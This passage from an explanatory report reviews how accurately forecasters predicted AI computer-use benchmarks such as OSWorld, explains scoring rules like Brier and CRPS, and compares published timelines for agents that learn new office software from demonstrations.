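Researchers could build such a series without waiting years by running models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the same private portals, with the same recordings, and dating each result by the model's release. METR built its trend this way, testing the closest available substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 after OpenAI had withdrawn the originals. The researchers would have to decide whether one fixed model writes the skills for every agent or each agent writes its own. In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5's average score rose far more with its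 own skills than with a smaller model's, so the two designs could produce quite different trends.

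## How accurate have past forecasts of computer use been?

No benchmark has measured learning from demonstrations for long enough to test forecasts of it. The nearest substitute is OSWorld, the benchmark of short desktop tasks, because several groups published dated predictions of its top score. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported a survey by the website AI Digest in which the median respondent expected a top score of 60% at the end of 2025. The actual top score was 72.6%. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 65% by about August 2025, and agents passed that level about a month late. The survey underestimated progress and the scenario slightly overestimated it, so the record shows no clear bias in either direction.

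### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A small prediction market, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, let people bet on the range in which the best AI score would fall. Its undated prices implied a total probability of about 57% for the ranges above 70%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The market's forecast scores (0.57 − 1)², or about 0.18. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The market's score is −ln(0.57), or about 0.56. Lower scores are better on both measures.

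| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 57% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score.

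Organisers average scores over many questions because a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in several areas. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

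That verdict depends on whether the weapons question is included. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void it because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average falls to 0.14, which is a good result.

### Scoring a date or a quantity

For a date or a number, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

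CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The calculation is simplest with whole years. Suppose a reliable expense agent arrives in 2029. One forecaster had spread her probability over four years, and another had named only 2028.

| By the end of | Spread forecast | Squared error | "2028" | Squared error |
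|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| 2028 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 2029 | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2030 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | | 0.33 years | | 1 year |

The penalty is in the same units as the forecast. For a forecast of a single date, it equals the time between that date and the agent's arrival. If the agent never arrives, the penalty grows every year, so the organisers have to choose a cut-off date.

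The same method works for benchmark scores. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024) collected forecasts on a public platform. When ten people had answered, the median was 70.8%, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 62.3% to 80.1%. Approximating the forecast as a bell curve with those quartiles gives a CRPS of about 3.2 points, compared with 12.6 points for a single guess of 60%, the survey's median.

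A single guess of 70.8% would have scored 1.8 points, better than the full curve (lower is better), because the centre was almost exactly right. The spread helps when the centre is wrong. If the same curve had been centred on 60%, it would have scored about 7.5 points, compared with 12.6 for a single guess of 60%.

Interval coverage is a cruder test. If a forecaster gives an 80% interval for each of many quantities, about 80% of the intervals should contain the true value. Survey respondents could add such intervals, and 109 of the 127 valid ones for OSWorld (85.8%) contained the outcome. Epoch AI first resolved the question at 66.3% and later corrected this to 72.6%, and the count may be based on the earlier figure.

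Forecasters can reach 100% coverage by always giving an interval from 0% to 100%, so coverage is meaningful only when considered with the width of the intervals. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) accounts for width automatically.

### What forecasters expected of OSWorld

The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents, and 352 of them answered the OSWorld question. They saw that the best agent so far had scored 24.5% and that people had scored 72.4%.

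Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, when OpenAI's Operator held the record at 38%. They forecast that agents would reach 65% in "mid 2025". They also expected 80% from a leading company's unreleased model in December 2025 and from a public model in April 2026.

| Forecast | Target date | Predicted | Actual best | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
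| Metaculus, ten forecasters | End of 2025 | 70.8% | 72.6% | 1.8 too low |
| Metaculus, 11 forecasters, June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% | 0.3 too low |
| *AI 2027* | End of August 2025 | 65% | 45% to 60% | 5 to 20 too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2026, public model | 80% | 80.4% | 0.4 too low |

The survey's error depends on which score counts as the best. The 72.6% is Agent S3's best-of-ten score. The best single model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 66.3%. Measured against that score, the survey was only about 6 points too low, half its error against the 72.6%, and the ten Metaculus forecasters were 4.5 points too high. Measured against OSAgent's 76.3%, the survey was 16 points too low.

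Among respondents who gave reasons, according to Epoch AI, those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that developers would solve with enough effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without a graphical interface, though probably few people knew that at the time.

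The median Metaculus forecast was closer, and almost exactly right, but only about a dozen people took part, and a group that small can easily be right by luck. They also made the forecast in June 2025, when half the year had already passed.

### Was *AI 2027* late?

Two blog posts reached nearly opposite conclusions about the 65% forecast. In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found that the best score was 45.2%, about 20 points short, and suggested that such milestones might take six months instead of three. In early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) described the forecasts as late "by weeks, not months".

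The difference is mostly due to timing. Between those two posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on 29 September, and an early version of Agent S3 scored about 70% on 3 October. Benchmark records rise in jumps when companies release new models, so a forecast can look much worse if it is checked just before a release than just after.

The forecast was also vague about its date. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied to the July post that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, but accepted that the middle of the period was also a natural reading. *AI 2027* allowed about 150 days from publication to the end of August, and agents took about 183, or 82% of the predicted pace. According to a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the best score was 60% as early as 4 August if every type of system counts, which would make the miss at the end of August about 5 points.

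The forecast referred to the original OSWorld, but the later scores come from the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The switch raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to about 36% but lowered Operator's from 38% to 31%. One critic of the October post estimated that the best score on the original tasks was still only about 55.6%, and that progress was therefore about 46% slower than predicted.

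At least one sceptical forecast was inaccurate too. A comment on the July post suggested that OSWorld scores might level off at around 70%, because many tasks depend on websites that change. By August 2026, the best single models had scored above 86%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted, across all its numerical predictions. The weakest benchmark result was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue beat the forecast of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

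A scenario is also likely to run ahead of events if its author chooses the most likely length for every step, because each step can turn out much longer but only a little shorter. Several commenters on the October post made this point. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. The author's scenario will last five months, but the average total time is 9.5 months, and the chance that every step takes one month is 3%. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

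### Which way do forecasts usually err?

Beyond OSWorld, underestimates are more common, but not by enough to support a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and successful forecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The AI Digest respondents were far more optimistic about AI than most people, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They still underestimated progress on two of the five benchmarks by a wide margin.

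| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
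| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Recent news probably caused some of the errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake in May 2025, when he expected the FrontierMath record to pass 50% by the end of the year.

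The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR who came third among the 421 respondents, show how quickly the direction of errors can change. In January 2026 she concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, overestimating almost all of them except FrontierMath, and much too pessimistic about revenue. She also predicted there that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of exceeding about 15 hours.

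Cotra's forecast was out of date after about a month. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She gave more weight to results on individual tasks than to METR's uncertain estimate. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time.

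That new guess may be hard to score because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. Her forecast was also about programming, which agents have learned faster than computer use.

### Correcting a forecast from its record

A forecaster whose past forecasts were too low can raise her next median, most simply by adding her average past error. On the four survey benchmarks with percentage scores, the outcome minus the median forecast was 12.6 points for OSWorld, 20 for Cybench, −7.1 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 for FrontierMath, an average of 6.6 points.

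Adding all 6.6 points would be a mistake, because four questions can easily give that average by chance. A better correction shrinks it according to how much evidence lies behind it:

correction = m × τ² / (τ² + s²/n*), where n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average past error, s is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of questions, and ρ is the correlation between errors. The number of independent questions that would provide the same information is n*. The forecaster also has to choose τ, the size of lasting bias she would have considered normal before seeing any results.

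For the four benchmarks, s is about 12 points. With τ at 5 points, the correction would be 2.7 points if the errors were independent. But the same models set the records on most benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the correction falls to 1.4 points. This would raise a median forecast of 60% to about 61%.

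The survey's 80% intervals were about the right width for the five benchmarks, where 81% contained the outcome. They were too narrow for revenue and public concern, where only 145 of 222 (65%) did. For a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 65% interval extends 0.94, so respondents should have made those intervals about 1.36 times as wide.

Widening a date interval by a number of years on each side can push its early end into the past, so it is better to widen the ratio between each end and the central estimate. Suppose someone expects an event in four years, with an 80% interval from two to eight years, a factor of two either way. Raising that factor to the power of 1.36 gives about 2.6, so the corrected interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.3 years.

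For yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can shrink her log odds by a constant b:

logit(p′) = b × logit(p)

If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time, the correction factor b for her log odds is 0.5, and her next forecast of 80% should become 67%. But estimating b takes many questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 90% will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Cotra listed five tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each by the end of 2026. If her confidence is exactly right and the tasks are independent, she has about a one-in-four chance of getting three or fewer right.

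The AI Futures Project corrects its scenario by lengthening the time to each milestone. At 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone set 24 months after the scenario's start would arrive after about 37 months. The team then delays its dates a little more because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

The result depends on how the team combines its grades. It averaged them by category, partly because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power. This gave 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, depending on the type of average, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. At these rates, the same 24-month milestone would take 29 to 41 months. An error in a graph mattered nearly as much. METR's coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had mistakenly published.

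The correction also assumes that errors in forecasting next year's scores are informative about later events. The survey offers little support for this. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a good record on benchmarks may not carry over to work

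The survey's respondents made proportionally much larger errors on questions about the world outside benchmarks than on OSWorld and FrontierMath, and the errors went in both directions. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue, which relied on OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total in December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the better starting figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

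Forecasters can extend a long series of benchmark scores, but firms publish little about how much of their work agents do, and that quantity is harder to interpret than a score. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research, and the AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. METR later published a controlled trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. In an Anthropic survey, the company's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold gain in their coding. The two studies covered different people and different models, so neither settles how much AI was speeding up AI research.

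*AI 2027*'s description of computer use at work has held up better than some of its numbers. It described agents that could order a meal or add up a budget and impressed people in demonstrations, but often failed in practice and struggled to attract many users. The *AI 2027* team judged this broadly accurate for 2025. The scenario forecast both a 65% score on OSWorld and slow adoption, so the team did not expect a good score to mean that firms would hand over their office work.

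In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI employee tested agents more directly by giving them parts of the employee's own work. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, had to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack and to Epoch AI's own website. It transferred some of the text to Substack but made a mess of the footnotes. The employee gave a 10% chance that an agent would be able to do the whole task by the end of 2026, and then only very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. If an agent manages it in December 2026, the 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81.

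## What timelines do people give, and why do they differ?

No forecasting platform or survey seems to have asked when agents will learn unfamiliar software from a few demonstrations and then work in it reliably. The closest forecasts are about other events, with dates from the end of 2026 to 2050. Much of that spread exists because the events differ, from an agent that does a small firm's taxes to a system that beats professionals at every office job. But people forecasting roughly the same event can also differ by several years, mainly because they disagree about whether agents must learn on the job as employees do.

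### Questions with written rules

The closest question about learning comes from a prediction market, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, on whether an AI trained on a range of games would, before 2026, reach human level in an unfamiliar type of game after an hour of play. In July 2025 traders put the chance at 26%. They were probably right to doubt it, because models still scored close to zero on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, although GPT-6 Astra did far better by September. Success at games may not carry over to the employee's portal, because a player can fail at a game repeatedly, while the portal locks the form after one wrong tick.

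Metaculus has a question on OSWorld scores and two on general AI. On 26 July 2026, the forecasters' central date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone combines several tests, including learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in under 100 hours of play. The stronger one includes assembling a model car, which is unrelated to using software for tasks such as filing expenses.

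The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. For a typical expert, this implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

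A system that met this definition could learn one expense portal, so the panel would presumably expect that ability sooner. There is no way to tell how much sooner, and 2050 is at best a very loose outer limit.

### An agent that works like an employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He thought AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. He expected firms to onboard such an agent like a new hire, after which it would use the firm's software, message its staff and work on projects for weeks. He compared the models of the time to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier, and expected very long contexts to give them most of the background they lacked.

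In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the same comparison to reach a much later date. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, which Willison quotes, he said people should think of an agent as an employee or intern. He thought agents did not work by that standard because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and forgot what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix, which points to around 2035.

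Dwarkesh Patel, the host of that podcast, had set out his own dates in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that June. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search the user's email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel was sceptical, and named the years on which he would take an even bet:

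- **2028** for an agent that does his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week.
- **2032** for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would know his preferences and his audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

He had three reasons for doubting the earlier date for taxes. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, which makes training slow and expensive. Developers also don't have a stock of recorded computer work as large as the text of the internet. Finally, even ideas that look simple in hindsight take years to get working.

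yusu, in *Computer Use*, disagrees about the data. Billions of people do varied, purposeful work on computers every day, so the digital world offers agents almost unlimited opportunities to learn. The record since then supports each side in part. The best single model's score on OSWorld roughly doubled in the 13 months to August 2026, so scarce data did not hold back progress on short tasks. On the much longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0, where Patel's point about slow feedback applies most, agents were still failing more than half the tasks in early October. The forecast that Douglas and Bricken gave him therefore looks likely to miss.

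Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own estimate for Patel's video editor in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His hunch, which he called about 50/50, was that it would arrive in one to three years (2027 to 2029), and he was at least 95% sure it would arrive within ten. He expected the editor to work through general control of a computer screen, and said the lack of reliable computer use was one of the things blocking deployment.

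That hunch is a little later than his company's official position. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which the company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic uses the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can navigate the interfaces people use for digital work. The Redwood post is sceptical of the date.

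### What changed in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its dates more than anyone else discussed here. It forecasts when AI research will be automated and expects other office work to follow soon after.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

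The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was very different. It forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's whole research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

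The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post on the reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

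One report moved the forecasts by three years, which suggests that the earlier ones were fragile and the new ones may be too. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and acknowledge that it may contain modelling errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

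The companies' statements concern research and long tasks more than office software. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) suggests that, if current trends hold, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

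Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, or until roughly 2030 to 2035, which fits his earlier bet on 2032. Mowshowitz lists him among the people who shortened their timelines in November 2026, so he may no longer hold to 2032.

### What each date implies for the expense portal

The table shows these forecasts in the terms that matter to the employee. None specifies a number of demonstrations or a success rate, so the last two columns are inferences from the definitions.

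| Forecaster | Forecast | Degree of transfer implied | Reliability implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Plausible by 2027 | Different tasks in a firm's own software | A good employee's |
| Douglas and Bricken, reported June 2025 | End of 2026 | New data across many sites, with no demonstration | High enough to submit taxes, with the user approving doubtful items |
| Patel, June 2025: taxes | 50% by 2028 | New data across many sites, with no demonstration | A competent manager's |
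| Patel, June 2025: learning on the job | 50% by 2032 | Different tasks, with improvement over months | An experienced employee's |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About 2035 | Different tasks | An employee's or intern's |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About 50% by 2027 to 2029 | Different tasks, learned from past work and questions | That of an editor with six months' experience |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Target of March 2028 | New research tasks, mostly in code | Unstated |
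| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Any office task | Better than top experts |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Any office task | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| Metaculus, July 2026: weakly general AI | August 2028 | An unfamiliar game, learned by trial | Fixed test scores |
| Metaculus, July 2026: general AI | October 2032 | Varied tests, some of them physical | Fixed test scores |

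Some of these events would include the employee's case, since an AI that could automate all white-collar work could also file her claims after seeing three recordings. Anyone who gives full white-collar automation a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 should therefore give this narrower ability at least as high a chance. This applies only to whether the ability exists, not to whether her firm could buy it or whether it would cost less than $4.80 a claim.

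Patel's tax forecast doesn't imply that agents will be able to learn new software from a few demonstrations by 2028. Taxes are long and messy, but the forms are public and the agent would have read a great deal about them. An agent could do his taxes that year and still charge a trip to Lyon to the wrong cost centre in expense software it hadn't seen before.

### Can saved notes replace learning in the weights?

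The largest disagreement is over continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from its own work after release. In 2026 Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described the current substitute as consisting entirely of large collections of text files, such as saved instructions for using an expense portal, that software adds to the model's input.

Patel thinks text is a poor substitute for learning from experience. He says nobody would learn the saxophone if each student had to stop after the first mistake and the teacher gave written notes to the next, however good the notes became. He has the same trouble with his podcast. A model helping him write an essay starts making good suggestions after he has corrected several paragraphs, but loses that understanding when the session ends. A summary of the session often leaves out the reason for a decision, and the model later reverses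 it.

The best argument on the other side starts with programming. In his February interview, Amodei said that people rarely complain that coding agents lack a year's experience at the company, because an agent can read the code into its context and immediately learn what might take a new engineer six months. He argued that a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human reading, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel replied that code is unusual because it already contains a written record of the work, and that users notice models getting worse as contexts grow.

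For work on a screen, a million tokens hold much less than Amodei's comparison suggests. At UI-Mate's 1,800 tokens per screenshot, they hold about 555 screenshots. With one screenshot per action, at the pace of the recordings in *Work2Skill*, that is about 35 minutes of work. An agent could keep a few raw recordings of expense claims in its context, but not six months of them, so it has to turn most of what it sees into text.

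Most of what the employee's agent needs to know is easy to write down, such as using code 4410 for sales trips to Lyon, entering one line per receipt, and ticking the box last. In this respect, her portal is much more like a codebase than a saxophone. The modest gains from written skills on the altered tasks in *Work2Skill* are consistent with this, and *LearnAct* found that changing the weights can work less well than putting a demonstration in the input. Patel's objection is stronger for jobs that depend on taste, such as editing his videos.

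Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay with a view between the two. He agreed that learning on the job matters and also had a median of about 2032 for dramatic change, but he thought reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does, where people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. Judging results matters a lot for expense claims, because the portal accepts a wrong cost centre without showing an error, so the finance department's rejections would have to reach the agent somehow.

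Opinions on the date of a solution differ as widely as those on the timelines themselves:

- Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026", according to a second-hand account in gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).
- Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.
- A co-author of *AI 2027*, replying to Patel's June 2025 essay, gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028.
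- Patel gave an even chance by 2032.

Douglas's forecast had not come true by August, if Pathways AI's description was right. The last two forecasts differ mainly because of a disagreement about whether AI will speed up AI research. The *AI 2027* co-author expects automated coding to speed it up so much that many years of progress happen in one to three. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. METR's report on Anthropic gives the co-author some support because it suggests that research can speed up before continual learning exists, but it doesn't show that faster research will find the missing algorithm.

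In an excerpt published as *From Dario’s February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat*, Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary, and suggests that leaving it out might even be a way to make AI systems safe. Keeping what an agent learns in a skill file also has a practical advantage for a firm, because its accountants can read the file and correct a wrong rule, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

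### Will agents still need demonstrations?

Demonstrations would matter little if an agent could work out how to use any program from a written request. This is nearly the case for common desktop software, since recorded demonstrations barely raised Claude Opus 4.8's strict success rate on the general tasks in *Work2Skill*.

The agent might also learn a firm's conventions without a recording. Amodei's video editor would look through past edits, read what people say about the interviews and ask Patel and his staff questions. An expense agent could look through the employee's last 50 claims. These would show which cost centre goes with each kind of trip much better than one recording of the Lyon claim.

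In his December essay, Patel makes the strongest case that this will not be enough. He points out that AI companies pay an industry of suppliers to build environments where models practice using particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel. People don't need to practice every program in advance, and if models do, their training will never cover a portal that one firm built. He accepts that it makes sense to train models on common tools once for everybody, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific skills.

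How far this applies to the portal depends on how much skill agents carry over from the software they practised on. Neither *Work2Skill* nor *UI-Mate* tested this on truly private programs. The closest results come from the personal and office tasks in *Work2Skill*, where GPT-5.5 still did much better with a recording.

As agents get better at working from instructions alone, they will probably stop needing demonstrations to find buttons well before they stop needing them to learn what a firm wants. Even then, a two-minute recording captures things that an employee does without thinking and would not mention in a written request or a conversation, such as leaving the confirmation box until last. An agent could learn that by asking, but only if it knew the order mattered.

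### Do scores predict use at work?

People with short timelines mostly extend trends in test scores or in the pace of research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), argues that these trends overstate what AI can do at work, citing figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks leave out the untidy work that fills most jobs because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

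Naam's post and the AI Futures Project's November update came out in the same month, and both rely on information from inside AI companies. Naam finds a slowdown relative to the forecasts, while the update finds an acceleration. They can both be right, because models can improve quickly on an index of capability without staff trusting them with much longer jobs. Naam looks mainly at how long a task staff at OpenAI and Google can hand over, while METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models improve. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable detail, so nobody can yet run his test on Anthropic.

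Patel made a related complaint in December 2025, writing that models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted.

The best counterexample is programming. Three months after Karpathy said that agents did not work, he reported that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Scores on programming benchmarks had been rising for years without much effect on his work. He thought the models had crossed a threshold of coherence, although they still made the mistakes of a hasty junior programmer and needed close watching.

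Computer use might follow the same path, with agents having little practical effect until they reach some level of reliability and then causing rapid change. If so, scores would predict use badly for years and then quite well. But Karpathy could read and test every change before accepting it, and no portal tests an expense claim as thoroughly, so agents that file claims unattended probably need to be more reliable than the threshold he described. His change of mind was about programming, so it does not retract his ten-year estimate for agents in other jobs.

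### How long will firms take to adopt it?

Patel calls slow adoption an excuse for what AI still can't do. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy almost at once. Patel argues that an AI that really worked like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy an agent that had already proved itself instead of risking an unknown hire. Firms spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on wages, and he thinks they would be buying far more AI if it could do the work.

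Amodei agrees that current systems are well short of that ability, but he thinks adoption takes time anyway. Anthropic's coding tool is easy to install and popular with programmers, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. They have to get legal and security approval, persuade managers to pay, and plan the rollout to thousands of staff. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

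Amodei takes this delay seriously enough to limit Anthropic's spending on computing power. Patel asked him why the company was not buying as much as it could if it expected such powerful AI within one to three years. Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years after the technology arrived, or possibly five, and buying data centres a couple of years too early could be ruinous. Adding those one to five years to his 2027 to 2029 forecast for the technology gives 2028 to 2034 for very large economic effects.

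Firms could also shorten the wait themselves. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi argues that firms will reorganise work around what models can already do instead of waiting for an agent that fits a job designed for a person. The employee's firm could drop the confirmation box, publish its list of cost centres and let the agent save drafts. Each change would make the claims easier to automate even if the agent didn't improve.

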